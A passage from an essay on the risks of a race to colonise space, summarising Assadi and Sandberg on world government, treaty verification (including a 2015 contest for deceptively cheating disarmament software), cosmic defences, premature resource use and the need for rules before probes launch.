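Someone who put these chances at 60, 50 and 50 per cent would have to accept at least a 15 per cent chance of an evolutionary future, leaving aside human extinction and AI takeover. Assadi does not argue for any particular figures. The formula does not measure waste, because colonists could produce a future nobody chose without consuming most of the universe's resources.

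A world government could ban wasteful launches, but it would have to last. If it broke up after a million years, it would have governed for only a small part of the future.

Without a world government, rivals might build robots to enforce a treaty, if they could trust robots they had designed together. Assadi describes a 2015 contest to write software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. The code had to look honest to expert readers but secretly cheat. The winning program could pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country would get credit for dismantling a weapon it had kept.

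A strong defence might allow each group to ignore the competition, as the sea once protected hunter-gatherers on remote islands from farmers. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, so no invader will be able to cross between them. But Assadi points out that people would still have to be willing to give up consumption now for benefits that far in the future.

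The winners of a race for galaxies might gain a great deal by waiting to use them. Sandberg cites an argument that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰, because the same energy allows far more computation when the universe is colder. A race that burned only a little fuel could therefore still waste much of this value if fear of attack made the winners use up their galaxies at once.

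This is why Sandberg warns of major waste if settlers leave without good rules, even though he does not think large-scale settlement would waste significant resources on travel. Rules would be hard to add later. A message sent one year after a launch would not catch a probe travelling at 0.99c until 100 years after the launch, or one travelling at 0.99999c until 100,000 years after it. Rivals would have to agree before the first launch, and each would need evidence that the other's probes carried the agreed instructions.
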